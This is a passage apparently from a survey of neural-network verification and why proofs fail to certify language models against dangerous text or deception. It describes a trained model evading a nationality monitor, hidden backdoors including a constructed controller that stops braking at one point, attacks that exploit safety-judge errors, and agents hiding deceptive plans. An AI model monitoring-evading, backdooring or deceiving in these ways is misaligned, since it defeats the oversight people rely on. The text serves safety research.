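The researchers tested the translation on bird photographs and on a table of credit applicants. The language models identified the right object or attribute in 85 to 98 per cent of cases and the right operation in 95 to 100 per cent. The detector found the object in the photograph much less often, in 23 to 55 per cent of cases depending on the settings. In 83 per cent of cases at least one setting succeeded, but someone would have to recognise which one. The paper also outlines a version for sound, which the researchers did not implement.

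If the detector marks the wing instead of the beak and the user doesn't notice, the verifier may prove a statement about the wing. Even a well-placed rectangle includes some background around the beak.

Other errors come from what the translation leaves out. A request about a "noisier" flower doesn't specify how much noise, and the language model's output has no field for an amount. The output for credit applicants also contains only an attribute and an action, so it can't include the 50 in a rule about "applicants younger than 50". The translation replaces "classified correctly" with "keeps the same label", which a wrong label can satisfy, and the bird classifier mislabels about a quarter of photographs to begin with.

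Elboher and colleagues conclude that users can work in natural language "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". This is true of the verifier's result for the formula it receives, but not of the whole process from the user's sentence to that result. The approval step reduces the risk for a single photograph, but it requires a person to check every one.

### Features inside a language model

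A specification could also refer to a language model's internal features. For example, engineers might require a system to refuse whenever a "growing pathogens" feature is active. The activation patterns for handwritten digits used the classifier's own units, but a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network as an interpretable stand-in.

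A *sparse autoencoder* takes the vector that represents a token at some layer, converts it into a much longer list of features, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Training keeps most features at zero for any input. For GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers and the list has 24,576. A *transcoder* has a similar list of features but imitates the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

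In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested whether the 20 most active features stay the same when a text is reworded. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two. When one word was replaced by a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's autoencoder fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained. The other eight combinations of model and stand-in had worst-layer overlaps of 0.37 to 0.70, or roughly 11 to 16 features. When a language model rephrased the text, GPT-2's autoencoder kept only about two of the 20.

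These figures probably overstate the effect of actual synonyms. Ladner and Althoff recorded the internal vectors for several rewordings, enclosed them in a box, and searched the box for the worst point. In their main example, a question about how someone could "culture a sample", the synonym change replaces "someone" with "somebody". The search found a vector for which all four biological features disappeared from the top eight but, as with the embedding gap, that vector need not belong to any sentence.

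The researchers also used a verifier to bound how far the stand-in can be from the model. For an autoencoder, the property is

for every vector h in the box, no coordinate of h differs from its reconstruction by more than δ.

Both the smallest δ they could prove and the largest error that attacks found grew in later layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the trend.

Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the proved δ by about 90 per cent and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the median bound was still about 50, in a layer where the boxes had a median radius of only 0.69. For boxes with a radius of 0.01, a similarly retrained autoencoder did worse than the original, with a median bound of 30 instead of 11.

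Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they always stay in the top 20. To prove this for a feature, they compute the range of every feature over the box and check that fewer than 20 others can reach the feature's lowest value. More features may stay in the top 20 than this test can prove, because those others may never all be high at once. The researchers attribute the low number mainly to the language model, whose predicted next token changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym rewordings. If the model is that unstable, a faithful stand-in for it should be unstable too.

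An autoencoder can also be stable without being faithful. Ladner and Althoff point out that if the same harmless features were always active, they would overlap perfectly under every rewording. Even a faithful autoencoder may have no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

### Circuits and compact proofs

Another way to explain a network is to find a *circuit*, a small part of it that produces nearly the same output as the whole. Researchers usually remove components one at a time by setting them to fixed values, and check on sample inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replaced this check with a proof in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They fed the same input to the full network and the circuit, and used α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a ball around each image.

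| Images | Components kept, sampling | Sampled circuits that were robust | Components kept, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with proofs were robust, as the method requires. Few of the sampled circuits were robust, although they were almost as small and took less than a second to find.

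Finding the smallest circuit is harder. Suppose three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with "exclusive or", so that the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing any single component changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ doesn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing components one at a time doesn't miss groups like this. Their experiments used small image classifiers. The proofs establish only that a circuit matches its network, so people still have to work out what the circuit does.

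*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and others, used explanations of how networks work to shorten proofs about their accuracy. The networks were tiny transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but with 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, that takes 16.8 million runs. If attention picks out the largest number and the rest of the network copies it to the output, a program can check those two steps in the weights and derive a lower bound on accuracy with much less computation.

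This bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation makes the bound lower or the proof longer, so the bound also measures the explanation's quality. Such a bound is possible because "the largest number" has an exact definition, unlike "fog" or "pathogen". The main obstacle was that small, patternless errors built up through the network, and the proof had to allow for the worst case for each. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to assess explanations and cites two successors, one from 2024 and one from 2025.

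### What a measured link would need

Using a learned model to specify a concept that has no exact definition leads to a regress. To prove that a generator produces realistic fog, a verifier would need a specification of realistic fog, but the generator was trained because there wasn't one. A third network could judge the pictures, but then someone would have to check that network. The regress ends only when people compare the model's output with the world, and they can do that only for a finite sample.

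The proofs can still be useful, since engineering proofs usually depend on measured quantities, such as how quickly a car can brake. Wu and colleagues add that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They also recommend that people check the generated changes, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this advice. But inspecting counterexamples can't reveal gaps in the generator's coverage, because every counterexample is an image the generator can produce.

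Coverage has to be measured separately, and the proof has to allow for the error found. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem by Wong and Kolter that, under favourable training conditions, a real altered image is very likely to be within a small distance β of some generated image. Since the two images are not identical, the specification should include that distance:

for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ β, the classifier labels G(x, z) + e as y.

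Katz, Corso and colleagues likewise propose combining generated variation with added noise in future work.

For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could choose β, then collect new photographs from the runways, weather and times of day in which the aircraft will operate. They would check that each photograph is within β of a generated image for the same position and heading, and count it as uncovered if it is not. As with sampled replies, if 1,000 random photographs were all covered, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.37 per cent of images are uncovered. If the controller uses one image per second, a 16-second run could still have up to a 6 per cent chance of including an uncovered image. Lowering that 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take about 59,000 photographs, all of them covered. An uncovered image would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer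 apply to that run.

For a "growing pathogens" feature, people would have to label new requests on that subject and count how often the feature is missing. Existing scores for feature labels are a poor substitute. Ladner and Althoff cite work in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models scored about as well as those trained on real ones. The measured rate of missing features would also apply only to requests sampled in the same way, not to requests an attacker has reworded until the feature disappears.

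## Why these proofs say little about dangerous text or deceptive plans

Companies that deploy language models want assurance that a model won't help someone make a weapon, and that an agent built on it won't pursue a plan it hides from its users. No verifier has proved either claim about a general-purpose model. Size is one obstacle, but a separate argument applies to small models too:

1. A proof needs an explicitly described set of inputs and an output condition that a program can compute.
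2. Whether a text is dangerous depends on what it means, who reads it and in what situation.
3. The proof must therefore use a proxy, a computable condition that stands in for danger.
4. Nobody knows how often the proxy is wrong on the inputs that matter, and attackers or training may seek out its errors.
5. The proof therefore doesn't bound the harm.

Most of this is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A proof about a proxy bounds the harm if people can also bound how often the proxy misses it.

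### Danger has no definition to prove things about

Taken literally, the requirement that the condition be computable is too strict. Mathematicians need only a precise definition, and they prove theorems about quantities that no program can compute. Verifiers need a computable condition because they have to evaluate or bound it for a particular network. The requirement for an explicit set of inputs is easy to meet, since "every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens" is one.

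Relaxing the demand doesn't help, because danger has no definition that a proof could use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one might define harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, but nobody could derive anything from that definition without a formula for their judgments. The paper also considers requiring only that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. A verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, and people would still disagree about borderline cases of harm.

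The same words can be safe or dangerous depending on who reads them. "The house will be empty until Sunday" helps a burglar as well as a neighbour who has agreed to feed the cat. A program whose only input is the sentence can't determine which of them is reading it.

The danger of some text depends less on the reader. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous to give to almost anyone. But a model can word them in countless ways, or include errors that make them useless, so a program would have to work out what the text means. A program can avoid this difficulty only when the harm lies in a known string. For example, it can detect a leaked password by comparing strings, much as BEAVER's oracle detects listed email addresses.

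### Proxies that err on the side of caution

A proxy can reject many safe texts and still support a useful proof, as long as it never accepts a dangerous one. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss *conservative* conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, if a customer-service model can only choose among 200 replies that people have vetted, the proof that every output is on the list takes one line.

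But the vetters have to consider each reply as an answer to every possible question. "Yes" is a harmless answer to "Are you open on Sunday?" but may be a lethal one to "Can I take these tablets with wine?" They could remove "Yes" and keep only replies such as "Please ask a pharmacist", but the safe system would then do very little. For models that write freely, researchers instead use word lists, classifiers or other language models as oracles, and these both miss harmful text and flag harmless text.

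### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of language models that researchers use as safety judges. The auditors attacked four open-weight models in five ways. People then labelled 6,642 replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22 per cent) harmful. Four other judges rated a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did little better than guessing. For requests with no added attack, one of these judges correctly rated 45 per cent of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 per cent of those from a larger Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels.

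These figures probably make judges look worse than they are on ordinary replies, because every reply in the sample had already misled or alarmed one judge. A more serious limitation for anyone who wants to rely on a certificate is that the audit gives no estimate of how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. People labelled only flagged replies, since labelling the rest would have used up the budget on refusals. Unlike false alarms, misses make a model look safer than it is.

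The human labels were a proxy for danger, because the labellers counted a reply as harmful when the model complied with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked.

An attack can exploit a judge's errors without being designed to do so. One attack in the audit, Best-of-N, tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the auditors corrected for false alarms. An attacker can search in the same way for harmful text that a filter misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which attacks could make judges rate every harmful output as safe.

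A model can learn to exploit a proxy's errors during training, even without an attacker. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise.

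Even if a verifier had correctly proved that no summary mentions nationality, the decisions would still have depended on it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to warn that a proxy which tracks people's judgement of harm in normal situations may stop tracking it once a system is optimised against the proxy.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful replies from safe ones.

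### From flagged replies to harmful ones

A known limit on the oracle's misses would turn a proof about the oracle into a bound on harm. Let q be a proved upper limit on the probability that the oracle flags a reply, and let m be the share of this model's harmful replies that the oracle misses. The oracle flags the remaining share, 1 − m, so

(1 − m) · P(harmful) = P(harmful and flagged) ≤ P(flagged) ≤ q.

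Dividing by 1 − m gives

P(harmful) ≤ q/(1 − m).

With q = 0.001 and m = 0.05, the probability of a harmful reply is at most 0.00105, so the misses barely raise the limit. With m = 0.99, the limit is 0.1, a hundred times the proved figure. BEAVER's "safe" verdicts allow q as high as 0.1. With q = 0.1 and m = 0.9, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a more general relation that includes false alarms. If the judge flags a share h of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones, then

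flagged rate = f + (h − f) · harmful rate.

If the flagged rate is q, setting f to 0 and h to 1 − m gives a harmful rate of q/(1 − m). For a given flagged rate, false alarms mean that fewer replies are harmful, so ignoring them does not underestimate the harmful rate.

The conclusion of the five-step argument should therefore be that a proof about a proxy doesn't bound the harm *by itself*. Bounding the harm also requires measuring m, which is hardest for the rare harms that people most want to exclude.

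To be 95 per cent confident that m is at most 0.05, people would need to test the oracle on 59 harmful replies from the model and find that it missed none. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 590,000 replies to find that many. Their own labels would then give them a good estimate of the rate of harm, and the oracle would add little. They could find harmful replies faster by provoking the model, but m would then describe provoked replies, which the oracle may miss more or less often.

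Statistical methods can make better use of a small number of human labels. Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from these labels, apply the judge to a much larger set, and adjust the test for the uncertainty in those estimates. They prove that this beats using the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. In one comparison, they tested whether a model's failure rate was below 25 per cent, using 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. Every practical method did worse than an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that uses limits on the judge's error rates to estimate a model's failure rate. These methods could help a developer who has a stable population of users and a fairly common type of failure, but the 25 per cent threshold in Feng and colleagues' comparison is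 far above a failure rate of one in 10,000.

m is also an average over the prompts that produced the sample. If an attacker asks for the answer in a code the oracle can't read, m may be 1 for the replies. The oracle then flags nothing, so q can be 0 for that prompt even if every reply is harmful. Erase-and-check depends on its filter in the same way.

### The same plan can be sincere or deceptive

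Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. This definition refers to an aim and another party's beliefs, neither of which has to appear in the text.

Suppose an office agent writes to its manager, "I'll move the customer records tonight, check them tomorrow and then delete the old copy." The plan is sincere if the agent intends to check the records honestly, but deceptive if it has already altered them and wants to destroy the evidence. Any condition computed from the text alone returns the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Using a more accurate language model as the oracle wouldn't help, because the two messages are identical.

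One remedy is to let the condition use more than the text. If the record of tool calls shows that the agent altered the data, a program can compare the message with that record, much as Soteria checks refund amounts against a reservation. This should catch many lies about recorded events, but it can't distinguish between two agents that have the same record and send the same message but will act differently next.

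Smith and colleagues argue that classifying such cases requires knowing what the system believes and how it would behave in other circumstances. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One could tell whether the dog is more like the poker player by watching whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. The same question applies to the loan model, whose critical summaries could come from a plan to evade the monitor or from a learned habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

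Some questions about what an agent would do in other circumstances can be written as relational properties. For example, engineers could require an agent to produce the same plan whether or not the prompt mentions an auditor. This requirement is precise, and a verifier could in principle check it by comparing pairs of inputs, as it does for monotonicity. But an agent that deceives everyone in the same way would satisfy it, and adding detail for the auditor would violate it even if the agent were honest.

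Beliefs are harder to put into a formula. If a prompt asks a model to play a dishonest salesman, its false statements may only be part of the requested role. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can seem to change what a model treats as true. A model that contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere may therefore be answering honestly in the new context.

A specification could refer to a detector that reads the network's internal activity instead of its text. The inequality for harmful replies would apply to this detector too, with m as the share of deceptive plans it misses. To estimate m, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that too few are available. They consider several substitutes valuable but insufficient, such as counting statements the model believes to be false, taking labels from its written reasoning, or deliberately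 training models to deceive. In 2025 they accepted labels based on written reasoning for the models of the time, but doubted that this would remain a complete solution.

### Different behaviour outside the certified regions

A deceptive system might behave well wherever people check it and differently elsewhere. Certificates can't rule this out if they leave any inputs uncovered.

Suppose a verifier has certified a network f on several balls or boxes, and let p be an input outside all of them. Every certified input is then at least some distance r from p. Measure distance by adding up the changes in the individual inputs, written ‖x − p‖₁, and define

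s(x) = ReLU(1 − ‖x − p‖₁/r).

The function s is 1 at p and 0 at every certified input. A few extra ReLU units can compute it, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Adding a large multiple of s to any output of the network f gives a second network that matches f on all the certified regions but has a completely different output at p, so every certificate for f also holds for the second network.

The braking controller, whose certificate stops at 10 metres, shows how little has to change. At a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, it orders 30 per cent braking. Now subtract

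30 · ReLU(1 − (|d − 30| + |v − 20|)/20)

from its output. At that point the altered controller orders no braking at all. For distances up to 10 metres the new term is 0, so the certificate still holds. In a language model, the extra units could respond to a rare phrase instead of a distance and a speed.

The construction doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks. Someone who thinks the altered version is unlikely may well be right, but they need evidence beyond the proof, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the network. A verifier could also detect the change by checking the region around p.

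*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an untrusted trainer can deliberately hide a *backdoor* in a network, a mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the output by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find the backdoor in any reasonable time by querying the network. For certain simple training methods, even someone with the full weights and training data can't find it.

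Suppose no efficient program can distinguish a robust classifier from a backdoored one that has an adversarial example near every input. A sound verifier can't certify the backdoored classifier as robust, so if the verifier is also efficient, it must almost always fail to certify the robust one too. Developers can avoid this problem by training networks whose robustness a verifier can prove, because such a proof rules out a backdoor within the certified radius. No comparable proof is available to show that a model behaves honestly on every prompt.

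A less powerful attacker can't hide a backdoor as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the network has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule for identifying triggers by running the same training procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to recover. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model may not have.

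### Proofs about the world instead of the text

Some researchers believe that proofs can establish claims about harm if they cover more than a network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They write that someone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements and run only versions that provably meet them.

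In their plan, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs attached. The plan doesn't depend on verifying large neural networks, which they consider too messy. Secure hardware would run a program only after checking its proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would need similar proofs before they could act. An AI smarter than its users could write the programs and proofs, because even a smarter AI can't prove a false theorem.

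Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that because every computer has finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, which a capable adversary may find. This is correct for a formula about a fully described machine, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. The argument doesn't help with "never lies", for which they give no formula.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems that combine a verifier and a safety specification with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Engineers could then write specifications about outcomes ("nobody is injured") instead of outputs ("the filter flags nothing"). This would account for the fact that danger depends on the reader and the situation, because the model would include both.

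The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99 per cent after ten steps and 37 per cent after a thousand.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. That suits a robot that must avoid pedestrians, since people can only walk so fast, but it suits text much less well. The message about Sunday fails if the set includes a reader who burgles empty houses, so it can be proved safe only by leaving such readers out.

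In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing tool, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather that person spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also dismisses proofs about neural networks with billions of weights as out of reach. That is fair for dangerous text and deceptive plans, but too sweeping for local robustness, which Lipschitz bounds have certified for an image classifier with two billion parameters.

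Much of the dispute concerns DNA synthesis machines. Tegmark and Omohundro want them to require a proof that a design is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on every tissue it might reach. Nobody has such a proof for the synthesis machines in use today.

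Defenders of the approach answer that proving narrower properties would prevent much of the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably can't synthesise *certain* pathogens. A program can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, so proving that the machine never makes a listed sequence doesn't require simulating the human body. A pathogen missing from the list would still get through. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with well-specified problems, such as computers that nobody can access without valid credentials.

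This is a good answer to the charge that the whole programme is unrealistic. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the critics are right about "safe for humans" and the defenders about "not on this list". But success in proving narrow properties doesn't support the broader hope of an AGI that provably never lies. It is easy to prove things about a login rule because a computer either accepts a credential or rejects it, and nobody has found an equally clear test for lying.

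### Undecidability is not the obstacle

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues make a more sweeping argument against safety proofs. They argue that no procedure can establish that a superintelligent system is safe, because such a procedure would solve the *halting problem*. Solving that problem requires a program that can decide, for any program, whether it eventually stops, and computer scientists have proved that no such program exists.

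*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre that studies existential risk, explains the argument. If a checker could decide whether any given program ever takes an unsafe action, it could also decide whether any harmless program P stops. It would only need to check a new program that runs P and then takes an unsafe action, because that program is unsafe exactly when P stops. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker can't exist. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends this reasoning to other questions about what programs do.

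CSER replies that this result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers need a proof about a particular program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

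The halting problem doesn't arise for a language model with a maximum length for prompts and replies, because the model has a finite number of possible inputs and each run ends after a limited number of steps. If the oracle that judges replies also always finishes, the question is decidable, since a program could in principle check every possible reply to every prompt. There are far too many prompts to do this in practice. The halting problem does arise for an agent that can run any code for an unlimited time, but limiting its memory or running time makes the question decidable again.

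Even if a computer could try every prompt in a second, someone would still have to supply a program that decides which replies are dangerous.

### When proofs are cheap and specifications are not

A more serious objection to the five-step argument is that AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In a harder task, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person supplies only the specification and AI writes both the program and the proof. Success rates were 27 per cent in the programming language Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny. These figures understate what AI can do at the end of 2026. AI can also build the tools, as it largely did with the verifier Vibecheck.

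Tegmark adds that a 300-line checker is enough to validate such proofs, so people don't have to read them. If proofs are easy to produce and check, they could widen the certified regions and leave fewer places for unexpected behaviour. This approach may have a limit for neural networks. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, and nobody has shown that every true statement of the form "no counterexample exists" has a short proof. If some don't, then some correct properties will have only very long proofs, and even a better prover couldn't find short ones.

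Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't change the argument about meaning, proxies and their errors, because that argument doesn't depend on how hard proofs are to produce. The main difficulty would then be finding a formula worth proving.

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and AI could immediately prove that it does. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input completes the specification. For "writes no dangerous text", each new condition excludes some bad replies, but nobody knows when the conditions are complete.

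Tegmark responds by proposing to deploy verified programs instead of powerful networks. If a network discovers a better way to steer a rocket, people would have it write the method as code and then verify the code. This is attractive for rockets because engineers can state the requirement in numbers. Hatfield-Dodds also supports AI-written verified software, but doubts that it will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so some risk from networks will remain. Open-ended conversation is probably one of those things. Hatfield-Dodds adds that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

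AI could also help write specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose formulas, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates give different results. Finding these cases seems the most promising use, because people are often better at judging an example than at writing a rule. For example, two definitions of a harmful reply might differ only on a question about mixing cleaning products, and a person could decide which result is right.

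Each decision improves the formula but takes human attention, which stays scarce even when proofs become easy to produce. People also see only the disagreements the AI finds. If both formulas accept the same dangerous reply, comparing them won't reveal it. An AI with something to hide could leave out the revealing cases, and a proof that its code meets the resulting formula would still be valid.
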